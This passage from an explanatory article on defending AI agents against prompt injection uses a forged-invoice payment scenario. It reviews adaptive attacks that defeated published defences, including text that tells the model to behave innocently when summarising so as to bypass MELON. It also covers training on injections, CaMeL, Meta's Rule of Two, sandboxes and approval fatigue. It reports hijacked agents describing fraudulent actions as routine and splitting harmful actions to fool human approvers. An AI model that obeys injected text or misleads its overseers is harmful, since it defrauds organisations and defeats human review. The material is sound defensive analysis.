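Permissions can go out of date during a job. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permission decisions made when it started, even after an attacker has taken over one of its components. The agencies recommend that a central service approve or refuse each request as it arrives. OpenAI adds that stopping an agent and cancelling its access are separate steps. A token the agent has already passed to another service may still work after the agent stops, and cancelling a token doesn't halt work already under way.

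Neither OpenAI nor NIST measures how many attacks these controls prevent. The controls mainly limit what a hijacked agent can reach and for how long. They make agents less convenient to use, since an agent will sometimes lack a permission it needs and have to stop and ask. They also don't stop the forged invoice, because the clerk's own agent pays the wrong account while doing the task it was assigned, using a fresh token for scheduling payments.

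### A document is harmless until someone runs it

Computer users learned to be more careful with programs than with documents. Opening a letter in a word processor only displayed it, unless the letter contained a small program or exploited a flaw in the word processor. A plain-text invoice could mislead the person reading it, but it couldn't do anything to the computer. An AI agent, however, may act on the invoice's text as soon as it reads it.

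Developers can try to make the model ignore hostile instructions, or they can limit what happens when it follows them. The first approach is easier to add to an existing agent, and researchers have tested it much more.

#### Filters and training against a determined attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The developers of most of these defences had reported near-zero attack success rates, often after testing against a fixed list of known attacks.

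Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks instead. In their search method, a language model proposes several hostile texts, the researchers' software scores how close each one comes to working, and the model rewrites the most promising ones. This repeats until an attack succeeds or the attacker gives up. They also trained attacking models by reinforcement learning and ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. They gave the attackers ample computing power rather than a small, fixed number of attempts.

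Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90 percent of the time. The table shows the results of the search attack on seven of them, all meant to stop prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to help the model tell trusted text from the rest | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
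| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate model screens the text | Above 90% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2 percent of the time, and against the two prompting methods as little as 1 percent of the time. A fourth filter, PIGuard, failed less often than the other three, but still failed 71 percent of the time.

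MELON is a defence that detects tool calls prompted by outside text. After a normal run, it asks the agent only to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call must have come from the outside text, because the user's request is no longer there. Attackers bypassed this check with text that told the model to behave innocently whenever it was summarising.

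Many successful injections got past filters because they looked like routine office rules, such as a note that staff must delete a temporary file whenever they reschedule a meeting. A filter strict enough to block that note would also block a lot of genuine email. The classifier that EchoLeak evaded had the same problem. Combining several filters did not solve it.

The attackers had some advantages that a criminal might lack. For example, when they attacked a filter, their search method received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, are now old. The study therefore shows that a well-resourced attacker could break these defences, but it is weaker evidence of how often an ordinary fraudster would. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

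*AutoPI* (2026) cites a study in which adaptive attackers with access to the models' internal workings succeeded more than 50 percent of the time against each of the eight agent defences tested. Passing an automated test is not enough to show that a defence is secure. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' search method succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

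#### When a larger training set gave a weaker agent

Developers often train a model on attacks that have worked against it. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found in November that a larger collection of these attacks doesn't always produce a safer agent.

They used two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against small models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 percent and produced 4,282. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each tool's injections, then tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three attacks not used in training. One attack used a fixed text, and the other two could make about 250 attempts per task. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B.

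The table shows the success rate of the most effective of the three attacks, and the share of 97 ordinary tasks that each agent completed when not under attack. Before training, Qwen completed 61.9 percent of those tasks and Llama 40.2 percent. "Imitation" means training the model to copy the actions it took before anyone added an injection.

| Model and training method | Attack collection | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
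|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | RL-Hammer | 27.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | PISmith (larger) | 47.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen, imitation | RL-Hammer | 15.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen, imitation | PISmith (larger) | 12.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | RL-Hammer | 25.0% | 29.9% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | PISmith (larger) | 27.5% | 25.8% |
| Llama, imitation | RL-Hammer | 15.0% | 15.5% |
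| Llama, imitation | PISmith (larger) | 20.0% | 16.5% |

The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but only one gap is large, at 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The other three gaps are one or two tasks out of 40, which could easily be chance, and even the gap of eight is not conclusive in a test this small.

The study also doesn't show that training on injections makes an agent worse than no training. Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already hijacked an untrained Qwen on them. Even the weaker trained Qwen model resisted the strongest attack on 21 of the 40.

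He and colleagues think the larger collection was less useful because it was repetitive. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse the trick in different words. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, not in method. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist little beyond that trick.

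Lost usefulness matters just as much to anyone running an agent. Training by imitation gave the lowest attack success rates but cut Llama's completed tasks by more than half. An agent can learn to abandon a job whenever a document looks suspicious, which stops the attack but may also lead it to reject a genuine invoice that says "please update your records".

PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, rewards an attack tool for finding new methods and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, attackers who could keep rewriting their injections succeeded on 0 to 10 percent of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. Qwen completed 65 percent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before training. This is good evidence that varied training can improve security without making an agent too cautious to do ordinary tasks. The result doesn't contradict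 Nasr and colleagues, whose attackers had larger budgets and included people.

#### The developers' reply

The companies that build agents mostly accept that training and filters can't guarantee safety. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness in all language models. OpenAI tells its customers to treat anything an agent reads as untrusted, and to enforce limits that still work when the agent is mistaken or manipulated. It says a second model can review an agent's actions and flag doubtful ones, but must not be the only protection against an action that should never happen automatically.

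Models have become better at resisting injection, and Gray Swan measured low attack success rates against Anthropic's models in 2026. A model that resists nearly every injection prevents many incidents, but a fraudster who can send thousands of invoices needs only one to succeed. The manufacturer therefore still needs a payment limit that doesn't depend on the model.

#### Designs that stop outside text from choosing actions

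CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates the model that plans the work from text that might corrupt it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads the outside text but can't call any tools. An ordinary program, called an interpreter, carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

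For the accounts-payable agent, the privileged model would write its plan before the agent opened the mail. The plan might be to extract the supplier's name and the amount from each invoice, find the supplier in the database, compare the amount with an open order, and pay the account on file. The quarantined model would then read the forged invoice. Even if it followed the hidden passage completely, it could only return a false name or amount, because it can't call the payment tool and the plan doesn't use an account number from the invoice.

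The interpreter's rules provide a second check. If a badly written plan took the account number from the invoice, the interpreter would record that the number came from an email. A rule that allows payments only to account numbers from the supplier database would block the call. This is close to Hardy's idea of capabilities, because permission depends on where a value came from as well as on which program makes the request.

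CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of the tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. This is a much better balance between security and task completion than Llama achieved after training by imitation, though the two results come from different experiments. CaMeL also protects in a different way, because even an attacker who finds a perfect wording for an injection only gains control of a model that has no tools.

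The design works best when someone can write the plan in advance, but an agent is useful partly because it can decide what to do after reading something unexpected. The design also depends on the rules being correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the interpreter inherits features of the programming language Python that make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow.

Meta's Rule of Two is simpler to apply to an existing product. It says that within one session an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

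- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should run only with human approval or another reliable check. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta but also covers actions such as payments.

Meta gives examples of each permitted pair. A travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so it must ask before booking anything. A research assistant reads the web and fills in forms, so it runs in a browser with none of the user's logins. A coding agent that can change a company's live systems may read only material from authors the company trusts. An agent can also switch pairs during a session, for example by browsing the web and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

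Meta reports no measurements of how much protection the rule gives or how much useful work it prevents, though the agent in each example gives up something its user might want. Meta also acknowledges that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail, and that some valuable uses, such as agents working in the background, don't fit the rule well.

#### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic

A sandbox's limits apply whatever the agent's model outputs. A coding agent in a good sandbox might follow a hostile instruction to search for passwords and find none, because the sandbox contains only the project's own files.

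Limits on outgoing traffic apply the same idea to stolen data. Without them, an agent with a command line can often get around narrower controls by using it to send the data. Meta suggests that an agent should open only web addresses that a trusted source has supplied, not ones it has put together itself. This would stop attackers from getting stolen text out by hiding it in a web address.

A sandboxed agent can still leak data through any route the sandbox leaves open. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, which lets a hijacked agent send confidential data in a plausible message. EchoLeak similarly sent data through a Microsoft service that the browser was allowed to contact. *Operationalizing CaMeL* therefore recommends combining a sandbox with checks on individual tool calls. These checks can control which data goes to which recipient, whereas a sandbox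 can only allow or block the mail server.

### A person who approves an action has checked it

Approval used to be a reasonable safeguard because requests were few and came from people. Before signing off a payment, a manager could read the invoice and ask questions about it. The manager also knew the colleague who had prepared it, and that colleague had a reputation to protect.

An agent can ask for approval hundreds of times a day. Asking too often trains its user to click "allow" without reading, even if nobody is attacking. NIST compares this to an attack on login systems in which a criminal who has someone's password keeps triggering login prompts on the victim's phone until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop.

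Suppose the accounts-payable agent handles 200 invoices a day and asks the clerk to approve each one. If a proper check takes three minutes, the clerk has ten hours of checking a day. The clerk will soon start approving invoices in batches, and the forged invoice will go through with the rest. The approval step would also leave the manufacturer with a false record that a person had checked the payment.

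The agent may also be the clerk's only source of information. A hijacked model can describe a fraudulent payment as a routine correction. In Reco's test, the Salesforce agent similarly told its user that an attacker's query was a precaution. Truong-Le and colleagues add that an agent can split a harmful action into steps that each look harmless to the person approving them.

A better arrangement requires approval only for a few actions that are costly or hard to reverse. If only ten of the 200 invoices need the clerk's attention, checking them takes half an hour. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could tell it that a payment doesn't need approval.

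OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer what a proposed action will change and where anything will be sent, instead of just the name of a familiar service. For a payment, an ordinary program should produce that description from the request itself, so that a hijacked model can't make it sound less alarming. A description such as "Pay £4,180 to an account we have never used" is hard to misread.

The agencies also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a human approver when the stakes are highest. This saves people's time, but the agents need to be independent, because agents that run on the same model and read the same forged invoice may all accept it.

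None of this guidance includes measurements of how often people wrongly approve agents' requests. The case for fewer approvals is therefore based on experience with other security prompts and on calculations like the one for the clerk, not on trials with agents. A manufacturer could run its own trial by mixing occasional fake requests in with the real ones and counting how many the clerk catches.

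### How well researchers have tested these controls

In their review of attacks on agents, Truong-Le and colleagues also collected 452 safeguards from the same literature. Sources linked a safeguard to a particular attack in 660 cases, but researchers had directly tested the safeguard against that attack in only 278 (42 percent).

| Result | Pairings | Share of the 278 tested |
|---|---|---|
| Strong protection | 32 | 11.5% |
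| Partial protection | 107 | 38.5% |
| Limited protection | 139 | 50.0% |

The other 382 pairings are untested, so they may include both good and bad safeguards. Some of the 32 strong results may also be too favourable. A result counts as strong in the review if few attacks succeed under the original test's conditions, and Nasr and colleagues showed how misleading those conditions can be when a test uses a fixed set of attacks.

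Most of the 452 safeguards aim to prevent or detect an attack. Only 48 try to contain the damage, through measures such as sandboxes, narrow credentials and human approval. Another 14 repair what the attacker changed, for example by removing poisoned memories, and two deal with the wider recovery after an incident. The counts cover ideas published up to July 2026, so they don't show what companies use. They suggest that researchers have focused least on what happens after an attack succeeds, although few people in the field now expect to prevent every injection.

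The review's two coders at first agreed on a safeguard's type only 69 percent of the time, so the exact totals are less reliable than the broad pattern.

### Official guidance in 2026

The most detailed government advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate. The American agencies NSA and CISA took part, as did cyber agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May.

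The guidance mainly advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should start small and give an agent more freedom only as they learn how it behaves. Until security methods mature, they should prioritise containment and the ability to undo an agent's actions over efficiency. The guidance also suggests first asking whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped, which might be safer than automating it with an agent.

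On 24 July, Australia's ASD (2026) recommended live monitoring of agents, records of what they do, and a way to interrupt them. On 11 August, ASD (2026) responded to an incident by repeating the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks and have a person review their actions. It warned that an agent may find a shortcut that technically achieves its goal but conflicts with what the user wanted.

In the United States, NIST is working on the narrower problem of identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper published in February, discusses how to identify agents and control what they may do. The NIST centre responsible has since summarised the public's comments and is still inviting more (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). Companies can use existing standards such as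 OAuth 2.0 to give each agent its own identity, but the rules specific to agents are unfinished.

#### Older controls that still work

The joint guidance treats the security of agents as part of ordinary computer security, and its appendix lists measures an organisation should have in place before it installs an agent. Nearly all of them are older than agents:

- **Least privilege**, which means giving each account only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task takes.
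- **Expiring credentials** in place of permanent passwords and keys.
- **Sandboxing, encryption and rate limits.** A rate limit might cap the number of payments in an hour, so that one hijacked session can't empty the account.
- **Checks on messages between programs**, to confirm that nobody has altered a message or sent an old one again.
- **Control over suppliers' software**, including the packages that an agent's tools depend on.
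- **A response plan** that the organisation has practised.

These measures still work because they don't depend on why the model requests an action. A payment limit of £10,000 stops a £50,000 payment whether the model is working as intended, has made a mistake or has been hijacked.

Other familiar controls also need to change. Checking an agent's permissions at login is too early, because an email it reads later may change its behaviour. Software that looks for unusual activity may miss an attacker who uses a trusted agent's identity to do things that agent normally does. Logs remain essential, but the agencies warn that agents produce huge, repetitive logs, which makes important entries hard to find.

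The joint guidance and the companies selling agents disagree about how much an agent should be allowed to do. Read strictly, the guidance would rule out the accounts-payable agent, because paying suppliers is not a low-risk, non-sensitive task. OpenAI's guide, which uses an invoice agent as an example, would let the agent pay routine invoices and require independent approval for anything outside its task. OpenAI has a commercial reason to prefer this approach, but it is defensible if the manufacturer builds the agent so that a hijacked model can't choose who gets paid.

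### Redesigning the accounts-payable agent

In the original design, one model had all three properties in Meta's rule. The manufacturer can't give up any of them entirely, but it can divide the work so that no single model has all three.

| Part | What it can do | What the forged invoice could still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Reader, a model with no tools | Turn one email into a form with a supplier number, order number, invoice number and amount | False entries on the form |
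| Matching program, with no model | Compare the form with open orders and pass on those that agree | A match, if the false entries fit a real order |
| Payment system | Pay the account on file for a known supplier, up to the value of an open order and within a daily limit | A payment to the genuine supplier |
| Message program, with no model | Send one of a few standard messages to the supplier's address on file | A needless message to the genuine supplier |
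| Clerk | Deal with exceptions | A chance to deceive a person |

The most important change is that the payment tool, which used to accept any valid account number, now accepts only a supplier number and an order number. The payment system looks up the account number, so no model handles it.

Each part has its own identity and a token that expires when the day's run ends. The reader runs in a sandbox with no network connection except to its model. It starts afresh for each email and keeps no notes, so one hostile message can't affect how it reads the next. The manufacturer moves password-reset messages to a different mailbox and runs the whole system in a separate cloud account from its public chatbot. It saves the text of each email with the resulting form, in a log that none of the models can change, so an investigator can later see what the model read.

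When the forged invoice arrives, its hidden passage may mislead the reader, but the form the reader fills in has no space for a new bank account. If the amount and order number match an open order, the payment system pays £4,180 to the real packaging supplier, perhaps a little early, and the fraudster gets nothing. When the genuine invoice arrives, the matching program finds that the manufacturer has already paid for that order and sends the invoice to the clerk.

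Reducing the risk also makes the system less useful. The original agent could write to a supplier about a missing order and interpret the reply, whereas the new system sends a standard message or leaves the problem for the clerk. It is mostly an older kind of invoice program with a language model added to read the mail. The manufacturer keeps much of the benefit, because the model can read invoices in almost any layout, but the design would be too restrictive for a business that wanted an agent to handle disputes by itself.

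The clerk handles invoices that don't match an order, payments above a set amount, new suppliers and changes to bank details. The manufacturer's other agent, which used to enter new suppliers in the database, can now only propose entries, so a fraudster can't use it to add a false account.

Some fraud remains possible. A dishonest supplier can bill for goods it never delivered, and the matching program will accept the invoice if the order is real. An attacker may also bypass the models by exploiting an ordinary software flaw in the payment system.

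The most serious remaining risk is a change of bank details. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so somebody has to be able to update the record. The clerk must first phone the supplier on the number already on file, and a second employee must confirm the change. A fraudster who has broken into the supplier's phone system, or who persuades the clerk to skip the call, can still get a false account into the database. The system would then send the fraudster the payment for every later invoice from that supplier, and all its automatic checks would pass.
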